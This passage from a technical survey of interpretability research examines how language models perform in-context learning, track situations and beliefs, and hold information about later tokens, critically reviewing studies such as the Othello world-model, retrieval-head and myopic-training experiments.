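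Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each measure overlapped little or not at all. But function-vector heads also tended to score high on induction, and induction heads on function vectors, so removing many heads of one kind often removed some of the other. They therefore repeated the ablation while sparing the top heads of the other kind. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially.

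On Olsson's measure, however, which is the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as the models grew. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Predicting the next word of a long document involves many repeated names and phrases, while completing a list of opposites requires the model to identify a relation.

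*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) supports this distinction. It tested a standard model, one that gained layers during training, and one that runs some layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads damaged learning from examples more than removing induction heads did. In two of the models, induction heads mattered more for predicting later tokens in a text once the researchers had removed enough heads. The models with added or repeated layers relied on induction heads more than the standard one did, so the relative importance of the two types of heads also depends on how a model is built and trained.

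The two kinds of heads may have a common origin. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none did the reverse. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that simple copying helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism. Their evidence is observational, and they propose testing the idea by removing induction heads during training.

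### Retrieval heads in long texts

In a long document, the needed words may be tens of thousands of tokens back, and the current token may have no exact match earlier in the text. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long unrelated text and asked models about it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that get the head's highest attention weight as the model copies them into its answer. In every model they tested, from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1.

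Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, lowered scores on this test to below 50 out of 100 in all the models tested. Switching off random heads had a much smaller effect. One hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, San Francisco. With some retrieval heads switched off, a model mentioned the sandwich but not the park, and with all of them off, it fluently recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead. When models made up answers like this, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink.

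These heads also matter when the model refers back to its own text. Without its retrieval heads, Mistral-7B did much worse on reasoning problems when it wrote out its steps, but hardly any worse when it answered immediately. To write out its steps, it has to refer back to the question and to earlier steps, whereas to answer immediately it can rely more on knowledge stored in its parameters.

The set of active heads changes from token to token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B used an average of about 13 retrieval heads per step, but 238 of its 1,024 heads were active at least once. Switching off the heads active at a given step hurt performance more than switching off the same number of generally high-scoring heads. This comparison favours the first group, because the researchers chose heads that had just found the right token. Still,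 other heads became active after the switch-off and didn't make up for the loss, so a list of the 20 heads with the highest average scores is incomplete.

Lin and colleagues also found that the final hidden state correlates strongly with which retrieval heads will be active one or two tokens later, and they interpret this as a sign of internal planning. The correlation doesn't establish planning, because someone who knows which word of a hidden sentence a model is copying can also predict the next two, just as "4" predicts "10" in the counting model. The researchers didn't alter the hidden state to see whether later retrieval changed.

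### Templates and ordinary text

Random names in 15 sentence frames are a narrow sample of language, so a circuit found with them might describe only how the model handles those frames rather than how it identifies indirect objects in general. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that researchers have seldom tested circuits outside the prompt format in which they found them.

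Some later results support the objection. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) looked at how GPT-2 small matches verbs to subjects and found two groups of templates whose circuits had almost nothing in common. For indirect objects, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* found several families of circuits instead of one universal circuit in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

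Rewording a prompt doesn't always change the circuit much. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced how Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B rate sentences. In one task, about 75% of the circuit's connections stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instruction. When they traced the circuit on two halves of the same data, the overlap was 65% to 70%, so some of the variation between published circuits may come from the sampling of prompts rather than a change in the model's method. When the researchers also renamed the labels in the prompt, the overlap in one test fell to between 39% and 56%.

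The steps a circuit performs may also be more stable than the set of heads that perform them. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that the algorithm for identifying indirect objects persisted across training and model sizes while individual heads changed, and that larger models used more components. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, similarly concludes that induction becomes more complex in larger models but keeps its basic principle. None of the experiments in this section covers the largest current models, so applying these findings to them is an inference.

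Researchers have tested some circuits on more than templated sentences. McDougall and colleagues measured copy suppression on web text from the start. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that a subject-verb agreement circuit also worked on other templates, naturalistic sentences and new words, but failed when an adverb came just before the verb.

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) identified the circuit that models use for sums written in digits, then tested the models on problems written in words. Models almost always got a given problem wrong when they didn't use the same circuit, and sometimes got it wrong even when they did.

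## Do models track the situation that the text describes?

A good continuation of "Carla drank all the coffee and put the cup down. It was now" is "empty". The word isn't in the prefix, so the copying circuits described in the previous section can't supply it. A model could predict it because "empty" often follows phrases like "drank all the coffee" in its training text. Or the model could represent the cup and its contents, update the contents when Carla drinks, and predict the word from the result. Researchers call this kind of representation a world model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes it as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves the world's structure.

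Many experiments use games and puzzles because a program can compute the correct situation at each step, which is hard to specify exactly for each word of ordinary prose.

### A board that appears nowhere in the text

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained small transformers on transcripts that list only the squares played, such as "C5" or "E3". Each square was an arbitrary token, and the data did not include the rules, the colours or the layout of the board.

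One model, Othello-GPT, was trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A second model, trained on about 112,000 championship games, erred 5.17% of the time. Memorisation can't explain the first model's accuracy, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

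Probes could recover the board from the hidden states. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares at the best layer of the model trained on random games, compared with more than 25% in an untrained network. Linear probes misclassified more than 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes did worse because the model represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. "Mine" switches between black and white with each move, so no fixed direction corresponds to "black". A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

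Both groups then edited the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the hidden state at the last move until the probe reported a different colour for one disc. They compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Without the edit, the two lists differed by an average of 2.68 errors, and with it by 0.12. On boards that no legal game can produce, the edit reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues did the same by simple addition:

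x′ = x + αv

Here x is the hidden state, v is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at one square, and α sets the strength. Flipping a disc this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

Edits like these can succeed by activating pathways that the model doesn't normally use. But both groups chose their edits to change the probe's output rather than the model's, and an accidental pathway is unlikely to produce the right list of moves for so many boards. The results are strong evidence that later layers use the board representation to select moves.

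Models don't always need to track the whole situation, however. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the complete list of legal moves often appears at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the model's internal board still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the model probably uses several circuits at once.

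### Which name goes with which fact

To answer questions about a text, a model has to represent which facts belong to whom. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used prompts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds a binding vector to the state at each name and each country:

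state at "Alice" = Alice + b₁, state at "France" = France + c₁

state at "Bob" = Bob + b₂, state at "Thailand" = Thailand + c₂

When asked about Bob, the model looks for the country with the matching vector, c₂, and answers "Bangkok".

To test this, they estimated the difference c₂ − c₁ from 500 samples, added it to the state at the first country, and subtracted it from the state at the second. LLaMA-30B's accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as expected if the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the vectors on the names instead of the countries had the same effect. Swapping them on both restored accuracy to at least 97%, so the edits hadn't simply damaged the states. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

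The vectors can transfer between different kinds of sentence. With three people in the prompt, vectors taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for vectors from the capitals task itself and 31% for random ones. The interventions worked better in larger models. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering format in which the model used a different mechanism.

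### Looking up a character's belief

A story can also require a model to track what each character knows separately. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied short stories in which, for example, Bob fills one opaque container with beer and Carla then fills another with coffee. They asked the model what a character believes a container holds. If the character hasn't seen it being filled, the right answer is "unknown".

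They found that Llama-3-70B marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It then uses these marks to find the answer:

| Layers | Position | What the hidden state contains |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers | Their own order marks |
| 33–38 | Each drink | The marks of its character and container, and its own mark |
| 34–52 | End of the prompt | The mark of the right drink, such as "second drink" |
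| 56 and above | End of the prompt | The drink itself, such as "coffee" |

A "lookback" is a lookup that uses two copies of the same mark. One copy stays beside the information and forms part of an attention key. The other moves to where the model needs the information and forms part of a query. The match between the two copies directs attention back to the information's position.

A patching experiment distinguishes the mark that identifies a drink from the drink's name. In the original story, the first drink is beer, and the question is about Carla's drink, which is coffee. In a second story, Carla comes first and her drink is tea. The researchers copied the state at the end of the second prompt into the first. When they did this at layers above 56, the model wrote "tea" in all 80 test cases. Between layers 34 and 52, it wrote "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not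 the answer to either prompt. The state copied at these layers therefore specified which drink later layers should fetch, without containing the drink's name.

The sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes the correct answer to a question about what Bob believes. Patching this sentence alone changed the model's answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places together did. This would be expected if the model has to match two copies of a mark. It is less certain what the lookup retrieves, because two characters are too few to distinguish the possibilities.

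The experiments used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so they show how it can succeed on simple templates but don't measure how often it tracks beliefs in longer fiction.

### When the list gets longer

Marks for order work well with two or three items. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an item. Take the prompt "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" In a second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. Copying the final state from the second prompt into the first can give different answers:

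| Mechanism | What the copied state specifies | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | jam |
| Lexical | The clause containing "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |

The reflexive mechanism is needed because attention only runs backwards. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the state at "Tim" can't contain "tea" because "tea" comes later. The model has to get a pointer to "Tim" from elsewhere and use it to retrieve the name. To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers repeated the test with an answer, such as "cod", that was absent from the first prompt. The model didn't write the absent word when they patched the usual layer, but it did when they patched the next one.

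At the beginning and end of a 20-item list, position almost completely determined the answer. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from neighbouring clauses. The group modelled the score of item i as

Yᵢ = w × N(i; p, σ²) + (lexical weight if i is the lexical match) + (reflexive weight if i is the reflexive match)

where N is a bell curve centred on position p, whose width σ changes with position. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, this formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the distributions of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than treating all items as equally likely (0.50).

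The same three mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers inserted 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first item. This may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### Situations that change

In these lists, a fact stays the same once the text has stated it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) treats retrieving such a fact as the easiest class of state tracking. In the next class, a later sentence can replace a value outright, as in "Ann now loves tea". Tracking shuffled objects is harder because each object's new place depends on where it was before.

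Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained Pythia and GPT-2 models on sequences of up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects. After each shuffle, the model had to output the current order. The obvious method is to apply one shuffle at a time, but in a single pass this needs about one layer per shuffle. The models instead combined neighbouring shuffles. For eight shuffles a₁ to a₈, the last position builds up the result like this:

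layer 1: a₇a₈

layer 2: (a₅a₆)(a₇a₈)

layer 3: (a₁a₂a₃a₄)(a₅a₆a₇a₈)

Each layer doubles the number of shuffles covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles. After layer 2, the state at the last position contains the combined effect of four shuffles, but not yet the order of the objects.

Patching and probing both supported this account. The researchers changed the first shuffle and then restored the original hidden states over the beginning of the sequence, one layer at a time. The length they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially with depth. The share of positions where a probe could read the correct order also grew roughly exponentially with depth.

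In their early layers, some models first worked out whether the arrangement required an even or an odd number of two-object swaps, which rules out half the possible orders. They then used the doubling method for the rest. The same model could learn to use this parity shortcut or the doubling method alone, depending on the order of its training data. Both approaches were accurate up to about the length of the training sequences and then failed abruptly, although models without the shortcut generally did better on longer sequences.

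The group trained its models on the correct order after every shuffle, which gave them much more direct feedback than ordinary text does. Researchers don't yet know whether language models use the same method to track situations in stories.

### A state made of probabilities

Often the text doesn't settle the situation. The best a predictor can do then is keep a probability for each possibility. Suppose a review consists only of the words "good" and "bad", and the writer is either pleased or annoyed. A pleased writer chooses "bad" with probability 0.2 and an annoyed one with probability 0.7. After each word, the writer's mood has a 10% chance of changing.

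Before the first word, both moods have a probability of 0.5. The reader sees "bad". To update the probabilities, multiply each mood's probability by the chance that it produces "bad", and then allow for a change of mood:

pleased: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.125

annoyed: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.325

These add up to 0.45, the probability of seeing "bad" at all. Dividing by it gives 0.28 for pleased and 0.72 for annoyed. A second "bad" moves them to 0.18 and 0.82:

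| Words so far | Pleased | Annoyed | Next word is "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| bad | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| bad bad | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

The general rule is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where η is the list of current probabilities, called the belief state, and 1 is a column of ones that adds up the entries. The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of producing token x and moving from each hidden state to each other one.

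Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers keep such belief states. They trained a small model on the output of a process with three hidden states. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for this process the possible points form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the model's final residual stream reproduced the fractal. The map still worked on new data when they fitted it to only 20% of the examples. When they fitted it to belief states shuffled among the inputs, it sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

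This experiment can't separate beliefs about the hidden state from predictions of the next token. In the review example, the probability of "bad" is 0.7 − 0.5 × P(pleased), so anyone who knows one can calculate the other. The group therefore used a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was. But if the first bit was 0, the third will repeat the second, and if it was 1, the third will be the opposite. A good predictor therefore has to remember the first bit even though it doesn't help predict the second.

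The trained model did retain this information. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between the correct belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token distributions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The belief states were spread over several layers and couldn't be recovered from the final layer alone. This makes sense, since the final layer only has to produce the next token.

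*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) extends the result to more realistic data. A hidden variable with eight states was planted in the training text, and a linear map could recover the model's belief state, which was noisier than an ideal observer's. In both papers, the linear maps show that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it to choose words.

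These results bear on whether coherence depends on structured state or only on probabilities, because a belief state is both structured and probabilistic. It assigns probabilities to possible situations rather than to next tokens, and it affects the text beyond the next token.

### Good directions from a bad map

A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without tracking the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that has no information about the board and always gives every column the same probability suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

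They therefore propose two stricter tests. In the compression test, two different histories lead to the same situation, and the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the histories lead to different situations, and if a continuation is possible in only one of them, the model should allow it only after the history that leads there. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01.

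The group trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using the shortest routes for taxi rides, shortest routes with some noise, or random walks. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and a probe usually found the current intersection. The stricter tests gave a different picture (1 is a perfect score):

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for location | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
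|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The researchers drew a map from the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass over others. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate was much better, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

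The shortest-route model also handled detours badly. It normally gave valid directions 99% of the time, but only 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and 8% when they replaced 10%. A detour puts the model on a route unlike those in its training data, but a driver with a correct map could still find the way. The random-walk model, which was trained on many aimless routes, still succeeded 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced this way.

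Language models showed a similar gap. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle with three people when the clues fixed the arrangement, but scored 0.21 on compression. Some of these failures may come from the probability threshold, since a change from 0.011 to 0.009 counts as a difference. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method that avoids sensitive thresholds. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds, and the detour results don't depend on a threshold.

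The Othello model trained on random games did well on both of their tests and played almost perfectly after detours. The one trained on championship games failed, although the two had similar results on probes and legal moves. Training on varied sequences seems to help a model represent the situation, whereas expert games and shortest routes leave out large parts of it.

### Local rules or a general model?

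*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) was less favourable to the Othello result. It tested how a trained model generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model further on a small sample, and looked at its predictions for other games. If the model generalises by board, two games that end in the same position should get the same label, and games that end in different positions often should not. The Othello models instead tended to generalise by the set of legal next moves, so they treated different boards alike if the same moves were available.

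The group ran a similar test in physics. A transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted the paths of planets accurately, even in new solar systems. The group then trained it to output the gravitational force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit them found laws that made no physical sense and changed with the data sample. The researchers conclude that the model had learned separate heuristics for different tasks instead of Newton's law.

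*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* cites an analysis that similarly found Othello-GPT's board representation fragmented. On this view, the network applies many local rules, such as one for a disc trapped between two particular squares, and has no general procedure for updating a board. The endgame results and the parity shortcut also show that models use simple rules where such rules work.

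But a model can compute a representation of the board with hundreds of small local rules instead of one general procedure. Editing that representation tests whether later layers use it, and the result would be the same in either case. The binding and lookback experiments have the same limit. They show what information later layers use on the tested prompts, but not whether the model would compute it correctly on unfamiliar ones.

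Behavioural tests are better at finding such failures but worse at locating their cause. If a model treats two histories of the same position differently, it may have no representation of the position, an inaccurate one, or an accurate one that it uses inconsistently. Testing a model by training it on a new task has a similar problem, because the model may learn the task from whatever information is easiest to access. In the three-bit process, the model's middle layers kept distinctions that its final layer lost. An Othello model could likewise represent the board in its middle layers and still learn new tasks from its list of legal moves.

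The two sets of Othello results also concern different squares. The edits by Li and colleagues changed an average of two or three entries in the list of legal moves, so they mostly tested squares that affected the next move. Vafa and colleagues found the model weakest at telling apart boards that have the same legal moves and differ only in ways that matter later. Rofin and colleagues found that probes read a square less accurately when it doesn't affect the next move, and they attribute this to the way the model is trained. A more direct test would be to edit one of these squares and check whether the model's predictions change several moves later, when the square's colour starts to affect which moves are legal.

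## Why does the state at one token hold information about later tokens?

The boards and belief states in the previous section describe the situation so far, but hidden states also hold information about tokens the model hasn't written yet. That alone doesn't show planning, since in the counting model "10" can be decoded from the state at "4" before the model has computed it. Researchers have measured how much later text can be decoded from a state, then studied training to find out why the information is there.

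### Later tokens in a single state

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reported an early measurement on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New York City". The state at "in" has to make "New" likely, and the paper tested whether "York" can also be recovered from that state.

Future Lens first trained a linear map to predict the token after next from one token's state alone, and the map was right about a quarter of the time. It then copied the state into the last position of an unrelated prompt, added the original next token, and checked whether the model continued as it had originally. The model did so about a fifth of the time with ordinary prompts, and more than 48% of the time with a prompt made of ten vectors trained for this purpose. For comparison, a table of which token most often follows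 each token was right 20.1% of the time.

The trained prompt worked best on states from the middle layers, while the next token was easiest to read from the last layer. This fits the transformer's design. No attention head reads the last layer's output, so later positions can't use information stored only there.

These figures come from one model, GPT-J, and only from places where it had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy was 95% when the model's confidence in the next token was above 90%, and 26% when it was below 30%. A state that represents the city of New York would make both "New" and "York" decodable, so the result doesn't require a separate representation of the second word.

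### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked further ahead. They trained probes with one hidden layer on the states of eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to predict six properties of the coming response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which of four animals a story would introduce
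- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer would be correct
- whether it would judge a factual claim correctly

The probes beat chance on all six, and usually also did so on a second set of prompts for the same task. When asked to predict the length of their answers, the models were much less accurate than the probes. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan part of the response as soon as they have processed the prompt.

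Their evidence is weaker than that. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because much of the response is predictable from the prompt alone. A reader can guess that the answer to "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" will be fairly long, and a story that starts on a farm is more likely to introduce a cow than a shark. The data also included states from partway through responses, a few tokens before the animal or the answer appeared, when they are easier to guess.

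For the animals and for answer correctness, the probes predicted well at the start of a response, worse in the middle and better again towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as an initial plan, a phase of local word-by-word writing, and a final phase in which the plan becomes clear again. But they trained the probes on states from the start and, for the animals, also from shortly before the revealing word, so the probes may have fitted the middle less well. They didn't alter the states, and they name the causal question as the main one for future work.

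### How far ahead?

A probe's accuracy depends partly on how much the probe itself can learn. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, therefore use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if A and B are independent and, with base-2 logarithms, one bit if both are the result of the same fair coin toss. Hidden states have too many possible values to count, so the group trained a second network to compress them into a limited number of codes. A was the code for everything the model had computed from the prefix in the layers before its last, and B was the code for its final hidden state at a later position.

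Researchers trained small models on two artificial tasks and measured the mutual information between a model's computation over the prefix and its states at later tokens. On sentences from an invented grammar, this fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token ahead. On a task of finding a path through a graph, it stayed high. When the path had two intermediate nodes, the prefix computation shared more information with the state that produced the second node than with the one that produced the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

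The graphs had two correct paths and a decoy, with no nodes in common. When a model wrote one correct path, its states on the prompt still held information about the other. They held 7.6 times as much information about that other path as about the decoy when paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when paths were longer. So a model can represent several good continuations and write only one. We would expect the same pattern at a fork between two answers if the model represented both.

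Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, because it can be high without any plan. The counting model doesn't plan, but if it starts from a random even number, its state at any point determines every later number, so the mutual information would stay at its maximum however far ahead one looked.

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, by Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), has the same problem. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to keep guessing the heights of random British adults. They collected 69 sequences of 60 guesses from each model, then used linear regressions to predict later guesses from the model's hidden states. Predictions were worse for guesses further ahead. But predictions of the third guess ahead improved as the model wrote more, until the regressions explained nearly 80% of the variation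 for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

Yan and colleagues argue that models are less certain how to continue text written by people than text they wrote themselves, so their early plans shift and later settle. A simpler explanation is that greedy decoding, which they used, tends to produce repetitive text. Once the text repeats, each token determines the next few. The regressions also used only 69 sequences, with more than 3,500 numbers per state, so a close fit is weak evidence.

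In a second experiment, the models were given 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and asked to continue the list. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.91, and its later numbers moved towards 10. When the 64 numbers were Llama's own, its first number averaged 9.39. This supports the idea that a model continues its own text more reliably, but the other results are mixed. Llama's first number differed significantly between the two conditions for five of the seven means tested. After its own text, it was closer to the true mean for three of these and further away for two. Qwen's first number did not differ significantly for any mean.

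### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Pretraining scores a model only on its next token at each position, so it isn't obvious why a state should hold information about tokens after that. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two possible reasons. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will help with later predictions, even if it doesn't help with the current one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the current prediction, and this happens to help with later predictions too.

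Next-token training can produce both, because the loss at a later position also depends on the states at earlier ones. To see this, imagine that each position had its own copy of the parameters, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, the gradient of the total loss is

Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, for all j ≥ i

For three positions, the terms form a triangle:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
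|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at position 1 | present | future | future |
| Computation at position 2 | none | present | future |
| Computation at position 3 | none | none | present |

The diagonal "present" terms improve each position's prediction of its own next token. The off-diagonal "future" terms train an earlier position to compute whatever lowers the loss at a later one. Training adds all these terms together because a real model uses the same parameters at every position.

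In what Wu and colleagues call myopic training, they remove the future terms from the gradient. Later positions can still use earlier states, but the gradient calculation treats those states as fixed, so training can't adjust them to improve later predictions. Any information in them that helps a later prediction is therefore a breadcrumb. The "myopia gap", the difference in loss between a myopic model and a normal one, measures how much pre-caching helps.

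### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which breadcrumbs aren't enough. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a signal that tells it which of two outputs to give:

with probability 1 − p: yₙ = xₙ

with probability p: yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer transformer can sum the sines of the last ten numbers in a sequence by computing each number's sine as it arrives, then adding the ten sines in its second layer when the sum is needed. A model that hasn't computed the sines in advance has to compute all ten at once in its second layer, which is much harder. But the sine of the current number never helps with the current output, so only the gradient terms from later outputs can train the model to compute it in advance.

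The table gives the loss divided by p. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

In the normally trained models, a linear probe could read sin(10xₙ), where xₙ is the current number, from the state after the first layer. The probe can't have computed the sine itself, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship. Even at p = 0.01, when any given sine has less than a 10% chance of ever being used, the models learned to compute it in advance.

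In a less artificial example, Wu and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padding each number to a fixed length with zeros, which are trivial to predict. With normal training, longer padding improved accuracy, which reached 99% on pairs of five-digit numbers. With myopic training, longer padding reduced accuracy on the same pairs from 39% to 5%. The normally trained model apparently used the positions of the zeros for intermediate work unrelated to predicting them.

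### How much does ordinary text need it?

For text, Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Trained only on the present prediction, but reading a normal model's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 with normal training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so breadcrumbs provide about 94% of the benefit. The third row measures how much a normal model gives up at the present token to prepare for later ones, and the difference is only 0.02.

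Wu and colleagues took pretrained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and trained them further, either normally or myopically. The gap between the two grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. These models had already learned to pre-cache before the myopic training began, so the experiment measures how well they do when training no longer supports it. It doesn't show how well a large model would do if trained myopically from the start, and even the largest model tested is small by current standards.

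Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in much smaller models, four-layer transformers that they trained on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, so the normal models gave the right token a little over twice the probability on average (geometric mean). This doesn't fit the idea that pre-caching matters only in large models. The gap may be partly due to shorter training. The story models trained for 1,000 steps and the GPT-2 models for about 9,000, so the myopic story models might have caught up somewhat with more training.

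Rofin and colleagues also checked which information depended on pre-caching. Probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from normal and myopic models. The exception was a passage's position in the original story. In normal models, pre-caching began to contribute to this feature partway through training. They conclude that a model can learn simple syntax without pre-caching but needs it for coherent text. The conclusion about coherence rests on the myopic models' higher loss, which measures coherence only indirectly.

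### Features learned at other positions

Besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs, there is another route, which Rofin and colleagues call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position. Suppose that at the end of a sentence, the next token depends on whether a quotation is still open. If the model learns to compute this there, the same parameters may also compute it in the middle of the sentence, where the next token doesn't depend on it.

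For a hidden state at a given position and layer, they split the gradient of the total loss into three parts:

∇L = ∇L(direct) + ∇L(pre-cached) + ∇L(shared)

The direct part passes through that state to the prediction of the next token, and the pre-cached part passes through it to later predictions. The shared part changes the parameters that compute the state, but doesn't pass through the state itself.

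The group tested the split on a task where the first ten tokens are random and the next ten depend on which token most often followed "A" in the first ten. The model has to mark every position that comes after an "A", much as a previous-token head does in the induction circuit. The mark doesn't help predict the random tokens, so it is useless when the model first computes it. Myopic models couldn't learn the task.

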